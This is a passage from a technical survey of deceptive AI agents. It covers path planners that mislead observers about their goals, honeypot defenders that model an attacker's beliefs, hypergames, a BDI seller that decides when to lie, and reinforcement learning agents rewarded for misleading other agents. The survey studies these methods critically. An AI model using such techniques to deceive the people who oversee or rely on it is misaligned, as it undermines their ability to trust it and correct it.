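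On the grid, the optimal plans consisted entirely of truthful actions, yet the recognizer without landmarks failed to rank the real goal first 72% of the time, compared with 31% for the recognizer with landmarks. A deceptive plan can therefore seem successful largely because the observer is weak.

### Planning when actions have uncertain results

*Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021) uses a Markov decision process, a model in which each action can lead to different states with known probabilities. This lets the plan account for events such as a delivery drone meeting a headwind or a car getting stuck in traffic.

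Their observer expects the agent to keep its costs down but otherwise to behave as randomly as possible. This is an application of the principle of maximum entropy, and a parameter α sets how much inefficiency the observer expects. The observer gives each goal G a probability proportional to

P(G) × exp(V_G(n) − V_G(s)).

P(G) is the probability the observer gave goal G before the agent moved. V_G(n) is the value of being at n for an agent that wants to reach G. If the observer expects an efficient agent, this value is roughly the negative of the remaining cost. The exponent is then Masters and Sardina's cost difference with its sign reversed, so the two observers rank goals in the same order if the goals were equally likely before the agent moved.

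In the triangle example, suppose the agent has almost reached the false goal. Its remaining cost to that goal has fallen by 8, and its remaining cost to the real goal has fallen by 4. An observer that began with equal probabilities would now give the false goal a probability of e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁴), or about 98%.

The planner adds up a penalty over the agent's path and makes the expected total as small as possible, on condition that the agent has the best possible chance of reaching its real goal. For showing the false, which Savas and colleagues call exaggeration, the penalty at each position is

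1 + P(real goal) − P(most likely false goal).

This is 1 at the start of the example and about 0.04 near the false goal. For ambiguity, the penalty is the sum of the differences between the probabilities of every pair of goals, which is zero when all goals are equally likely. The planner finds the best policy using linear programming, a standard method for minimizing a sum under constraints. It then solves a second problem to find the shortest of the equally deceptive solutions, because otherwise the agent could linger in places where the penalty is zero.

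The best deception depends on α, which sets how far the observer expects the agent to stray from the shortest routes. When α is low, a small departure from those routes is enough to mislead the observer. As α rises, the agent has to go closer to the false goal. At very high values, the observer expects any behaviour and learns nothing from what it sees, so the agent takes a shortest path to its real goal.

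Savas and colleagues also asked people to guess the agent's goal, which was not part of the earlier path-planning tests. They compared their planner's exaggerated paths with two alternatives, the route that visits the closest false goal first and paths from an earlier robotics method by Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa. That method starts with the shortest path and improves it in small steps, so it can miss a much better path elsewhere. Each participant saw the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of one path.

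The first study had 320 participants and used a map with two goals, with the shortest path as one of the comparisons. The new planner led people to the wrong goal ten times as often as the shortest path and twice as often as the robotics method. Going to the false goal first, a simple strategy from 2017, also did significantly better than both of those and was a serious competitor to the new planner on this map.

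In the second study, 240 participants saw a map with four goals. The new planner beat the false-goal-first route, but that route was the same as the shortest path because the closest false goal was on the way to the real one. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about false-goal-first routes that require a detour. The new planner did not differ significantly from the robotics method in how often people's first guess was wrong, but people were more likely to miss the real goal on both their first and second guesses with the new planner.

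These studies are good evidence that a path alone can mislead people, but weaker evidence about which planner is best, because each method supplied only one path on each of two maps. The participants were also judging a single agent they had never seen, which favors a planner that assumes a naive observer.

The planner can also limit how long the agent spends on deception. In an example based on real traffic speeds in Manhattan, the agent needed at least an 80% chance of arriving on time. With a limit of 30 minutes, it took a shortest route, and with 40 minutes it first crossed town towards the false goal.

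### Replanning at every step

All of these planners work out the whole path or policy in advance, so the agent has to solve the problem again if a road closes or the goal changes. In *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (Fang, Sadler and Blum, 2026), the agent instead plans a few steps ahead, carries out some or all of them, and plans again from its new position. Of the planners in this section, this one is the closest to a control loop.

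In each cycle, the agent lists the short paths open to it and calculates a cost C for each one. The cost is a weighted sum of terms for progress towards the real goal, deception and, if needed, a time limit or a smooth path. The agent then picks a path at random, with probability proportional to exp(−λC), so a larger λ makes it favour lower-cost paths more strongly. If two paths have costs of 1 and 2, the agent chooses the lower-cost one 73% of the time when λ = 1 and 98% of the time when λ = 4.

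The weights can change during the journey. In one set of simulations, a pull towards the false goal switched on after 40 steps and was gone 300 steps later, and either its rise or its fall could be gradual. In another, the false goal itself moved, and the agent adjusted its path to keep up the deception. Fang and colleagues also reproduced one of the problems from Savas and colleagues. With λ = 12, their agent stayed close to the path found by linear programming, and with λ = 4 it strayed further from it. The match is encouraging, but it comes from one simple map, and an agent that looks only a few steps ahead is not generally guaranteed to find the best path.

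To plan for several agents, the planner considers combinations of their short paths and adds penalties that depend on what the agents do together. The computation grows quickly with the number of agents. An agent with four possible moves and a horizon of three steps has 4³ = 64 paths. Four such agents have 256 paths in total if they plan separately, but if their penalties depend on one another's paths, the planner faces 64⁴ combinations, or nearly 17 million. Fang and colleagues suggest searching only the most promising combinations or letting agents plan separately and coordinate occasionally.

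Their team examples show what joint planning makes possible:

- Two agents shared an energy budget, part of which they could spend on deception. When movement used less energy for one agent than for the other, that agent made the larger detours.
- Four robots carried two rigid bars through two doors. One pair went straight to its door, while the other pair headed for the same door before turning to its own.
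- In a volleyball attack, three runners threatened one side of the net and a fourth kept a path open on the other. The planner didn't assign these roles in advance, so any runner could become the fourth.

Fang and colleagues measured whether the paths had the intended shape. In each of 500 runs around an obstacle, for example, the agent's direction was on average closer to the false goal than to the real one. Their cost terms are based on distances to the goals, and the planner doesn't calculate an observer's beliefs as Savas and colleagues do. The experiments show that the planner can coordinate misleading movements and adapt them to changes, but they didn't test how well those movements fool a person or a recognition program.

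### Is deception the end or the means?

Benke and colleagues object that work of this kind treats deception as the goal. The agents also aim to reach their destination, but most of these planners would choose the same path whatever the observer did with its false belief. The convoy's planner takes into account that the controller is guessing the destination, but has no model of how fast the assassin can get there.

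Adding an opponent that acts can change which path is best. Suppose a guard stands at the false goal in the triangle example and moves as fast as the agent. It stays there while the false goal seems at least as likely as the real one, then runs to the real goal, 6 units away. An agent that deceives for as long as possible travels about 12.2 units and reveals its goal with 4 units left, so it arrives well ahead of the guard. It would still win if it revealed its goal with slightly less than 6 units left. The shortest path that does this is only about 10.4 units long, compared with 10 for the shortest path overall. Deceiving for longer than this adds distance only to gain a lead the agent doesn't need.

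If the guard is twice as fast, it can reach the real goal in the time the agent takes to travel 3 units. The agent can hide its goal only until it is 4 units away, which is the radius of maximum probability, so the guard can get there first. The most deceptive path available would score perfectly on the measures of Masters and Sardina and still fail. The agent would need another kind of plan, such as one that blocks the guard's way.

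The criticism is therefore right about the measures, but the planners can still be useful for strategic deception. In the terms of Benke and colleagues, the permissive behaviour is for the guard to stay at the false goal until it is too late, and the required belief is that the false goal is at least as likely as the real one until then. A deceptive path planner can search for the most efficient route that maintains this belief, provided that another part of the control loop specifies which belief to create and for how long. However, it can only create beliefs about where the agent is going, and some deceptions also depend on other false beliefs, such as the Trojans' belief about what was inside the horse.

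*Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (Suttle, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) partly answers the objection by letting the observer block routes or make them harder to travel. The agent values deception because it can lead the observer to choose interventions that harm the agent less.

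## How can an agent reason about what its opponent believes?

The convoy's planner models only its target's belief about where the convoy is going. Many deceptions need a fuller opponent model. Someone who breaks into a computer, for example, has beliefs about what is on it, whether the files are real, and whether anyone is watching. The last is partly a belief about the deceiver. Researchers have represented such beliefs with probabilities, games that each player sees differently, and logical statements about who believes what.

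### Probabilities about another agent's probabilities

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models an agent that can't see the state of the world directly. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities after every action and observation, and chooses actions to maximize the total reward it expects over time. An interactive POMDP adds a second agent. *Cyber Attack Intent Recognition and Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs* (Shinde, Doshi and Setayeshfar, 2021) uses an interactive POMDP to control a honeypot, a fake machine that lures attackers.

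Each state in an interactive POMDP combines the physical state, such as which files are on the machine, with a model of the other agent. The model consists of that agent's current beliefs and its frame, which covers what it can do, what it can observe, how it thinks the world works and what it wants. The defender therefore assigns probabilities to combinations such as "the files are decoys, and the attacker is a thief who is 70% sure they are real".

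The attacker may also have beliefs about the defender, including beliefs about the defender's beliefs, and this nesting could continue forever. The designer limits it by fixing a level of reasoning. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about a level-0 opponent, a level-2 agent has beliefs about a level-1 opponent, and so on.

An agent in this framework can change the other agent's model only by changing what that agent observes. The other agent then updates its own beliefs. The framework therefore excludes actions such as overwriting a guard's memory.

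### One observation, two conclusions

*Modeling Cognitive Biases in Decision-Theoretic Planning for Active Cyber Deception* (Shinde and Doshi, 2024) illustrates the update with an attacker who doesn't know what kind of defender it faces. An active defender protects a critical machine but does nothing on a honeypot, where it has nothing to protect. A passive defender does nothing on either. The attacker at first thinks the two kinds of machine are equally likely, and so are the two kinds of defender. It then finds itself on a honeypot and sees the defender do nothing.

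To update its beliefs, the attacker multiplies the probability it gave each kind of defender by the chance that such a defender would do nothing. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. An attacker that takes the machine into account learns nothing about the defender, because both kinds would do nothing on a honeypot. An attacker that doesn't know honeypots exist can't take the machine into account. It expects an active defender to do nothing only half the time:

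| | Active defender | Passive defender |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the observation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of doing nothing on a honeypot | 1 | 1 |
| New belief if the attacker considers the machine | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of doing nothing, ignoring the kind of machine | 0.5 | 1 |
| New belief if the attacker ignores the machine | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The second attacker has made what psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, explaining someone's behaviour by what they are like and neglecting their situation. A defender that makes the same calculation from the attacker's side can predict that doing nothing will make it look passive.

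Shinde and Doshi also model confirmation bias, the tendency to underweight evidence against what one already believes. In their example, the defender now puts out decoy files, which only an active defender would do. An ordinary update raises the attacker's probability of an active defender from 0.334 to 0.739. A biased attacker first raises the probability of each observation to a power γ, which is 1 if the observation is just what the attacker predicted and falls as the two diverge, so surprising evidence counts for less. The biased attacker's probability rises only to 0.603. We can calculate from these figures that the ordinary attacker treats the evidence as 5.6 times as likely with an active defender, and the biased attacker as only about 3 times as likely.

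This formula can weaken evidence, but it can't make an attacker ignore proof. If the attacker were certain of what it had seen, and certain that passive defenders never use decoys, the probability of the observation with a passive defender would be 0. Zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so even the biased attacker would conclude that the defender was active. (The assumptions stated in the example imply exactly this, so the printed figures must include some doubt about the observation.)

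### Which decoy, and when?

The agent that Benke and colleagues propose works backwards from the behaviour it needs to a belief and then to a decoy. A defender that uses an interactive POMDP instead works forwards from each action it could take, predicting what the attacker will observe, how the attacker's beliefs will change, what the attacker will do next, and how much reward will follow. It repeats this for later steps and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. The defender evaluates deceptive and honest actions in the same way, so it has no separate search for deceptions that could make it overlook an honest plan.

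In the 2021 study, the defender wanted to find out whether an attacker was a thief looking for private data, a saboteur trying to alter data that a business depends on, or someone seeking lasting control of the machine. All three begin by looking around the machine. In an earlier version of the paper, *Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs to Recognize Cyber Attacker's Intent*, Shinde, Doshi and Setayeshfar (2020) explain that a program reading the machine's logs can mistake a search for security holes for a search for files. A defender that only watches therefore has trouble telling the attackers apart.

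Decoys help because the defender always notices when an attacker touches one. But they can also give the defender away. The attackers expect a machine to hold only one kind of valuable data, so a thief who comes across business data may suspect a trap and leave. Shinde and colleagues compared their planner with two common ways of running a honeypot, in 30 simulated attacks:

| Defender | Average steps before the attacker left | Longest attack |
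|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 4.42 | 7 |
| All decoys in place from the start | 2.93 | 6 |
| Interactive POMDP | 5.81 | 9 |

The planner did better by using its decoys selectively. Putting out all of them was worse than putting out none. It first gave the attacker false information about the attacker's own access rights, which made the attacker more likely to search for files or security holes. Once these searches suggested what the attacker wanted, the planner put out matching decoys. It often identified the attacker with certainty within six steps. Shinde and colleagues also ran the planner on a real machine against an automated attacker that used real exploits. There it came close to certainty but didn't reach it, because the logs were harder to interpret.

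The 2024 study ran 100 simulations of a level-3 defender against each kind of level-2 attacker. The unbiased attacker left after 2.37 steps on average, while the attacker with both biases stayed for 6.26. Besides waiting and leaving, the unbiased attacker used an average of 1.19 different actions and the biased one used 4, so the defender saw much more of what the biased attacker could do.

This difference probably comes more from ignorance than from bias. The biased attacker doesn't know that honeypots exist, so it expects the same reward for altering data on a honeypot as on a real machine. The unbiased attacker leaves because it recognizes the honeypot. Shinde and Doshi give no separate average for an attacker with only the first bias, but they trace one attack with and without confirmation bias. The bias changes what the attacker believes about the defender, but in both versions the attacker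 searches for files, alters the data and leaves.

The attackers in these simulations were programs, but the biases have some basis in observations of people. Shinde and Doshi cite the Tularosa experiment, in which people taking part in a simulated attack showed signs of confirmation bias and other biases.

### What nested reasoning costs

To predict an attacker's next move, the defender has to track every belief the attacker might hold. In the 2021 study, the attacker can receive 48 observations at each step. If each led to a different belief, one model of the attacker would become 48 models after one step and 48⁵, or about 255 million, after five. In practice, many of these observations either can't occur or lead to the same belief, but the number of models still grows very fast.

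Each level of nested reasoning adds computation because the agent has to solve its opponent's decision problem before its own. If an agent considers ten models of its opponent at every level, a level-1 agent has to solve ten problems besides its own. A level-3 agent has to solve 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110, unless it can reuse some solutions.

Shinde and colleagues use several approximations and shortcuts. They describe the machine with 11 variables, which have 4,608 possible combinations, and store the probabilities in diagrams that merge combinations with the same result. They start with 100 models of the attacker, work out which beliefs it could reach in five steps, and optimize the defender's actions for 200 representative beliefs. The planner then takes about 6 minutes to produce a policy that covers the rest of the attack.

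The 2024 level-3 planner took a little over 16 minutes on a less powerful computer. The two studies also used different problems, so we can't tell from these times how much longer planning takes with the additional levels. The times do show that three levels are manageable for one attacker on one machine. A defender protecting a whole network would have far more states to consider.

### Players who see different games

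An attacker that has never heard of honeypots leaves out the possibility of meeting one altogether, rather than underestimating its probability. Hypergame theory, which Bennett introduced in the 1970s, is designed for errors of this kind. A hypergame consists of one game for each player, each containing the players, actions and preferences as that player sees them.

Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, use the example of rock-paper-scissors between two players, one of whom doesn't know that scissors is allowed. With the usual scoring of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, this player sees a two-by-two game in which its own scores are:

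| | Opponent plays rock | Opponent plays paper |
|---|---|---|
| Play rock | 0 | −1 |
| Play paper | 1 | 0 |

In the game this player sees, paper scores 1 more than rock whatever the opponent does, so the player chooses paper. The opponent can then win with scissors, which the player didn't know was an option. The player loses despite reasoning correctly about the game it saw. The Trojans might have done the same if they had never considered that a statue could be hollow.

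Hypergames also have levels, though these are numbered differently from the levels in interactive POMDPs. At level 0, everyone sees the same game. At level 1, the players see different games but nobody realizes it. At level 2, at least one player knows that another may see a different game, and at level 3 a player also considers what others believe about each other's games. In the example, a level-1 opponent would think it was playing ordinary rock-paper-scissors and choose at random, scoring 0 on average against paper. A level-2 opponent that knew what the first player was missing would choose scissors and score 1.

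To choose a deception, the deceiver can go through each false view of the game it can create, work out what the target would do if it held that view, and find its own best reply. The basic theory describes a single moment, so a model of repeated encounters also needs a rule for how the players' views change. In rock-paper-scissors, the deception would work only once, because the target would see the scissors. A deceiver that wants a false view to last has reason to avoid moves that contradict it.

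The deceiver may also be wrong about what the target sees. Vane, who developed a version of hypergames for military planning, added a number g between 0 and 1 that represents the "fear of being outguessed". The value of a strategy is then

(1 − g) × expected score if the deceiver's beliefs are right + g × worst expected score.

Suppose the opponent thinks there is an even chance that the first player doesn't know about scissors, and that otherwise the first player will choose at random. Scissors then has an expected score of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Its worst case is a score of −1 against rock, so scissors is worth (1 − g) × 0.5 + g × (−1) = 0.5 − 1.5g. Choosing at random is worth 0 in every case, so if g is greater than 1/3, the opponent should choose at random and give up the chance to exploit the first player's mistake.

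Vane connected hypergames with the OODA loop in 2006, but researchers have been slow to build them into agents. Trencsenyi and colleagues found 380 works on hypergames up to April 2026, but the hypergame affected how an agent reasons or acts in only 49 of them. Twenty-two of the 49 were theoretical, 12 tested a model experimentally, and 15 tested a system in realistic conditions. Nine of those 15 used a simplified hypergame. Cybersecurity was the most common subject. Few of the 49 used hypergames for planning, and there is still no general language or simulation platform for agents that use them.

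A hypergame can take little computation if its games are small, but the number of games grows with each level and each added player. Two players need two games at level 1, four at level 2 and eight at level 3, while five players need 125 games at level 3. Each game also grows quickly as the players make more moves. Somebody must specify the games too, and Trencsenyi and colleagues note that agents have no general way to fill in Vane's version of the hypergame themselves as a situation changes.

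### Simulating an inference

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents have beliefs about the world, desires they would like to fulfil, and intentions they have committed to. Programmers usually write these as logical statements. In *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues use such agents to model a conversation in which one agent asks a question and the other may lie.

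Suppose a buyer asks whether a used car has passed its inspection. The seller knows that the car failed and isn't safe, but wants the buyer to think it is. The seller also knows that the buyer believes "if the car passed, it is safe". The seller combines the two accounts of theory of mind by using this stored knowledge to simulate the buyer's reasoning:

1. The seller imagines answering "it failed". It adds this to the buyer's beliefs and finds that the buyer wouldn't conclude that the car is safe.
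2. It imagines answering "it passed". The buyer's own rule now leads to the conclusion that the seller wants.
3. The seller estimates how likely the second answer is to work.
4. It gives that answer if the estimate is high enough for its character, and otherwise tells the truth.

The estimate is the product of the buyer's trust in the seller, the seller's skill at communicating, and the seller's confidence in its model of the buyer. With values of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8, it is about 0.26. A reckless seller lies if the estimate is at least 0.25, and a cautious one only if it is at least 0.75.

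Two theories of human communication shaped this model. Sarkadi and colleagues take from Information Manipulation Theory 2 the idea that a speaker can deceive by selecting part of the information, from which the listener will infer the whole, so the seller never has to say that the car is safe. Trust and communicative skill come from Interpersonal Deception Theory, which deals with the social side of deception. According to this theory, people who have too much to keep in mind are more likely to give themselves away, but Sarkadi and colleagues leave this out of their calculation. The third number, the seller's confidence in its model of the buyer, is their own addition.

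Multiplying the buyer's trust by the seller's skill is hard to justify. The seller uses its skill to judge how far the buyer trusts it, so a less skilled seller should make larger errors in both directions, but the multiplication makes it always underestimate. A cautious seller with a skill of 0.7 would never lie, even with complete trust from the buyer and complete confidence in its model.

Buyers have characters too. A credulous buyer believes the seller if its trust is at least 0.25, and a sceptical one only if its trust is at least 0.75. A buyer that doesn't believe an answer believes the opposite. With the numbers above, the results are:

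| | Credulous buyer | Sceptical buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless seller says the car passed | Thinks the car is safe | Doesn't think the car is safe |
| Cautious seller says the car failed | Doesn't think the car is safe | Thinks the car is safe |

In the bottom right cell, the seller tells the truth but the buyer still reaches the false conclusion. Sarkadi and colleagues call this unintended deception and take it as a sign that scepticism can harm the sceptic. The result depends on an odd rule that makes a sceptical buyer believe the opposite of what it hears, even when its trust is 0.7. A real person who distrusted a seller would more likely remain unsure and look for another source.

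The seller can't plan to tell the truth and be disbelieved, because its simulated buyer believes whatever it hears. The estimate of 0.26 is also misleading, because the buyer's character and trust determine whether the lie works. A seller that modelled the buyer's character would know the outcome.

The method needs little computation because the seller runs one short simulation for each possible answer. It plans only a single exchange, while Christian's planner can lead its target through several steps. Sarkadi and colleagues wrote their agents in Jason, a programming language for BDI agents that automatically labels each belief with its source. Their results cover every combination of characters and ranges of values, but they chose the values themselves and didn't compare the outcomes with how people behave.

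### Observers who see everything and still get it wrong

Most of these targets are mistaken because they lack some information, such as the existence of honeypots or the result of an inspection, but a magician's audience can be mistaken even after watching every move. According to Shinde and Doshi, *Extended Goal Recognition* by Masters and colleagues models confirmation bias as a kind of inertia, in which an observer stays slightly biased towards the goal suggested by the first few observations. The model weights evidence by how close the agent's behaviour is to an optimal path. Shinde and Doshi's own weights depend on what the attacker expected to see, so they also work for problems that don't involve a path.

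The order of the evidence therefore matters. Suppose an agent first walks in a direction that makes a false goal four times as likely as the real one, and then makes moves that are four times as likely if it is heading for the real goal. An observer without inertia is back at even odds. If inertia reduces the effect of the later evidence from a factor of four to a factor of two, the observer still thinks the false goal is twice as likely as the real one (a probability of 67%). If the agent made the same moves in the opposite order, the observer would give the real goal a probability of 67%. A deceiver facing such an observer should make its most misleading moves first.

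The formula that Masters and Sardina used for path planning can't represent this, because it doesn't depend on the agent's route. Two observers could agree on the whole route and still disagree about the goal.

### Comparing the three models

The raider in the two-corridor example could use any of the three approaches to plan its decoy:

| | Interactive POMDP | Hypergame | BDI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
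| What the raider represents | Probabilities for the defender's possible beliefs, abilities and goals | The game the defender thinks it is playing | Statements such as "the defender believes that heat means a raider" |
| What changes when the defender sees the decoy | The defender's probabilities | The defender's game, if the model has a rule for this | The defender's list of beliefs and what follows from them |
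| How the raider chooses | Highest expected reward over several steps | Best reply to what the defender would do in its own game | An action that leads to the desired belief and seems likely enough to work |
| What takes the most computation | Possible beliefs at each level | Number and size of the games | Actions and inferences to try |

An interactive POMDP best fits the corridor example, because the defender may or may not notice the decoy and the raider can watch what happens next. A hypergame would fit better if the defender didn't know that the building had a south corridor. A BDI agent would be easiest for an analyst to question, because its reasons are already in the form of statements. The approaches can also be combined, as in Shinde and Doshi's interactive POMDP, where the attacker doesn't know about honeypots, which adds something like a hypergame.

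### When the opponent model is wrong

All three approaches can fail if the deceiver has the wrong model of its target. The 2021 simulations did little to test this, because the attackers followed policies the planner had computed for them. The defender knew how each kind of attacker would behave, though not which kind it faced. A small difference in the attackers' beliefs could change the result. When attackers facing a level-2 defender thought there was even a 10% chance that decoys were in use, they often left quickly.

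An interactive POMDP deals with this by keeping several models of the opponent and updating their probabilities as evidence comes in. In one of the 2021 simulations, the defender mistook a thief for a saboteur and deployed the wrong decoys. It corrected its belief after further observations and replaced the decoys before the thief noticed anything. Keeping several models can also show that an uncertainty doesn't affect the choice of plan. In the corridor example, the raider may not know whether the defender will draw conclusions from silence, but the decoy plan is worth more than the honest one in either case, so the raider can use it without finding out.

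This works only if one of the models is roughly right. A model that isn't on the list has a probability of zero, and evidence can't raise it. The agent can still notice that none of its models predicts what it sees. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a way to detect such anomalies when it faces opponents who reason at a higher level than it does. These opponents exploited the agent less in two games, one with completely opposed interests and one with partly shared interests. A deceiver could use a similar alarm to tell when its target has stopped behaving as planned.

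The other two approaches mostly make the deceiver more cautious. A hypergame player with a high fear of being outguessed chooses a safer strategy, and a BDI agent with little confidence in its model is more likely to tell the truth. The agent can't use either number to identify which part of its model is wrong, and Sarkadi and colleagues don't explain how an agent should calculate its confidence or revise it after a failure. With dynamic hypergames, the deceiver at least gets a warning that its model may be wrong.

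A deceiver that correctly models its target's beliefs can still be wrong about how the target chooses its actions. Shinde and Doshi model attackers that always take the best action given their beliefs, even when those beliefs are biased. *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage* (2025) reviews research on "satisficing", in which people stop looking for the best option once they find one that is good enough. An attacker that satisfices might take the first valuable file it finds and never reach the defender's decoy.

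The attacker may also never engage. Turner, Guidetti and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* that most models of deception in computer security assume the attacker has already decided to engage. Shinde and Doshi's attackers can leave at any step, but every simulation begins with them already on the honeypot. If a real attacker found the machine suspiciously easy to enter and stayed away, the defender would have no chance to use its decoys.

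## Can agents learn to deceive without a deceptive planner?

The poker program Pluribus bluffed human players into folding. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game *StarCraft II*, learned to distract opponents by sending troops towards places it was not going to attack. Unlike Christian's planner, neither program searches for a false belief to create, but Park and colleagues count both as deception.

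AlphaStar learned its feints through reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives rewards, and gradually changes its policy, its rule for choosing an action in each situation. If misleading moves bring more reward, the agent makes them more often, whether or not it represents what the opponent believes. *The evolution of deception* distinguishes agents that learn a deceptive policy and "mindlessly apply it" from agents that deliberate. Many systems fall between the two, because a designer writes part of the deception and the agent learns the rest in training.

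### A designed rule on top of learned values

In Liu and colleagues' 2021 method, deceptive reinforcement learning, the agent learns only how to reach places. It learns one Q-function for its real goal and one for each false goal. A Q-function estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes a certain action now and acts well afterwards. A rule that Liu and colleagues wrote then uses these estimates to choose misleading actions.

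They tried two rules. With the ambiguity rule, the agent works out, for each goal, how much reward it has given up so far by not taking the best actions for that goal. If this loss is D, the goal's probability is proportional to exp(−D). Suppose the losses for three goals are 0, 1 and 2. If the goals were equally likely at the start, their probabilities are now 67%, 24% and 9%. Among the actions that bring it closer to its real goal, the agent takes the one that leaves these probabilities most even. It drops a false goal from the calculation when an action would no longer make progress towards it, because an agent that tried to keep every goal plausible zigzagged.

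With the irrationality rule, the agent weighs an action's value for the real goal against how badly the agent's whole path serves every possible goal. A parameter α between 0 and 1 sets the weight of the second factor. An agent with a high α wanders, so an observer learns little from watching it.

Liu and colleagues say that neither rule explicitly models an observer. That is doubtful for the ambiguity rule, which calculates how probable each goal would look to an observer. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* accordingly classifies their work as deception aimed at another agent's inferences, and contrasts it with deception learned by trial and error. The method's practical advantage is that the agent doesn't need a planner's model of its surroundings. In the Pac-Man tests, it learned its Q-functions by playing.

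The tests used 40 path-planning layouts and 10 Pac-Man maps. A naive recognition program estimated the probability of each goal, and the score was the average of the leading false goal's probability minus the real goal's. An honest agent scored −0.24, the ambiguity rule −0.16, and the irrationality rule −0.13 with α = 0.3 and −0.009 with a higher α. Even with the most deceptive agent, the program rated the real goal slightly more likely on average, and some of that agent's paths were more than four times as long as the honest ones.

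Liu and colleagues also showed partial paths to 69 people and warned them that the agent might be hiding its destination. After a quarter of the path, people did little better than chance, even with the honest agent. Liu and colleagues suggest that people suspected the honest agent of deceiving them.

### Paying an agent to mislead

Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) build deception into training in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*. In their game, Rescue the General, a red side tries to kill a general, a blue side tries to rescue him, and a green agent has a separate role. The agents don't know one another's roles, so red does better if blue mistakes it for an ally.

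During training, the deceiver receives a bonus on top of its score whenever it makes an observer less sure of its true role. The bonus is −ln ρ, where

ρ = probability of the action for the agent's true role / probability the observer gave the action overall.

Suppose the agent is red, but an observer thinks it is equally likely to be red or blue. The agent does something that red agents do 20% of the time and blue agents 60%. The observer expected this with probability 0.4, so ρ = 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 and the bonus is 0.69. By Bayes' rule, the observer's belief in red also halves, from 0.5 to 0.25. If the agent had done something that red agents do 80% of the time and blue agents 40%, ρ would have been 1.33, the bonus −0.29, and the belief in red 0.67.

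Aitchison and colleagues report that the bonus was effective at getting agents to deceive others, and that it also improved the deceiver's performance.

To calculate ρ, the agent needs an opponent model that estimates what the observer believes and what the observer thinks the agent can see. This model only affects the reward. Aitchison and colleagues discard it after training, and the finished policy acts without it.

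### Letting the reward decide what others should believe

This bonus only pays for hiding, so the designer has to know in advance that hiding is useful. Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, let the game's ordinary reward decide whether an agent should inform an observer or mislead it. Their method, D-BOS, adds a correction to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO:

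1. The agent estimates what each observer believes about its role and updates the estimate by Bayes' rule after every action.
2. A second network, the critic, learns from past play how much reward tends to follow when the agent is in a certain situation and the observers hold certain beliefs.
3. The program takes a run of k actions, chains the k belief updates together, and gets the critic's value for the beliefs at the end.
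4. It then works backwards through the chain to find how this value would change if the agent's probabilities for those actions were slightly different, and adjusts the policy in the direction that raises the value.

The fourth step is possible because every function in the chain is smooth, so the program can multiply their slopes. With two roles and one step, the slope of the belief update with respect to the logarithm of the action's probability is b(1 − b), where b is the observer's new belief in the agent's true role.

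Suppose the agent is a spy and the observer, after seeing its action, assigns a probability of 0.25 to its being one. The slope is then 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the critic has learned that being taken for a spy loses the agent 4 points compared with being trusted, the combined slope is −4 × 0.1875 = −0.75. Training then makes a spy less likely to take that action, which makes the action weaker evidence of being a spy. Now suppose the observer is another spy who doesn't yet know its partner, and being recognized gains the agent 4 points. The combined slope is now +0.75, so the same procedure makes the agent easier to recognize, without anyone having to specify which observer to mislead.

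The signal weakens when the observer is nearly certain. At b = 0.99 the slope is only 0.0099, and one version of the program ignores action sequences that end in such beliefs. A larger k lets the agent see the later effects of an action, but errors in its opponent model add up. If the agent misjudges the logarithm of each probability by at most ε, its estimates of an observer's beliefs can be off by a total of 2kε. With ε = 0.05 and two roles, each probability could be wrong by 0.15 after three steps and 0.25 after five.

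Sane and colleagues tested D-BOS in Rescue the General and in Avalon, where two spies try to sabotage the missions of three loyal players. The table gives the deceiver's win rates with their standard errors:

| Training | Avalon | Rescue the General |
|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 0.343 ± 0.032 | 0.101 ± 0.042 |
| PPO with the bonus for hiding | 0.243 ± 0.098 | 0.047 ± 0.011 |
| D-BOS, k = 1 | 0.363 ± 0.110 | 0.185 ± 0.073 |
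| D-BOS, k = 3 | 0.423 ± 0.088 | 0.205 ± 0.138 |
| D-BOS, k = 5 | 0.413 ± 0.039 | 0.066 ± 0.016 |
| D-BOS, k = 1, separate view for each observer | 0.557 ± 0.048 | Not reported |
| D-BOS, k = 3, separate view for each observer | 0.507 ± 0.012 | Not reported |

Only the last two rows are clearly better than PPO alone. In Rescue the General, for example, D-BOS with k = 3 is ahead by 0.104, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.14. In the last two rows, the agent predicts what each observer sees, whereas in the other D-BOS rows it uses its own view for everybody. Sane and colleagues conclude that Avalon requires planning over several steps, but their best result uses k = 1. The evidence that a good opponent model helps is stronger than the evidence that looking further ahead does.

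Sane and colleagues also report that the bonus for hiding did worse than no bonus, whereas Aitchison and colleagues had found an improvement. Neither difference in the table is much larger than its standard error. Sane and colleagues attribute the worse result to the bonus being short-sighted, because the program calculates it one step at a time. But each bonus is the logarithm of the ratio of the observer's old belief to its new one, so over a whole game the intermediate beliefs cancel and the sum depends only on the first and last. If the belief in red goes from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.1, the bonuses are 0.69 and 0.92, and their sum is ln(0.5 / 0.1) = 1.61. An agent that maximizes this sum therefore has a reason to plan ahead. The fixed direction of the bonus seems a more serious fault.

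All these agents faced opponents that had trained alongside them, so nobody knows whether their tactics would work on strangers.

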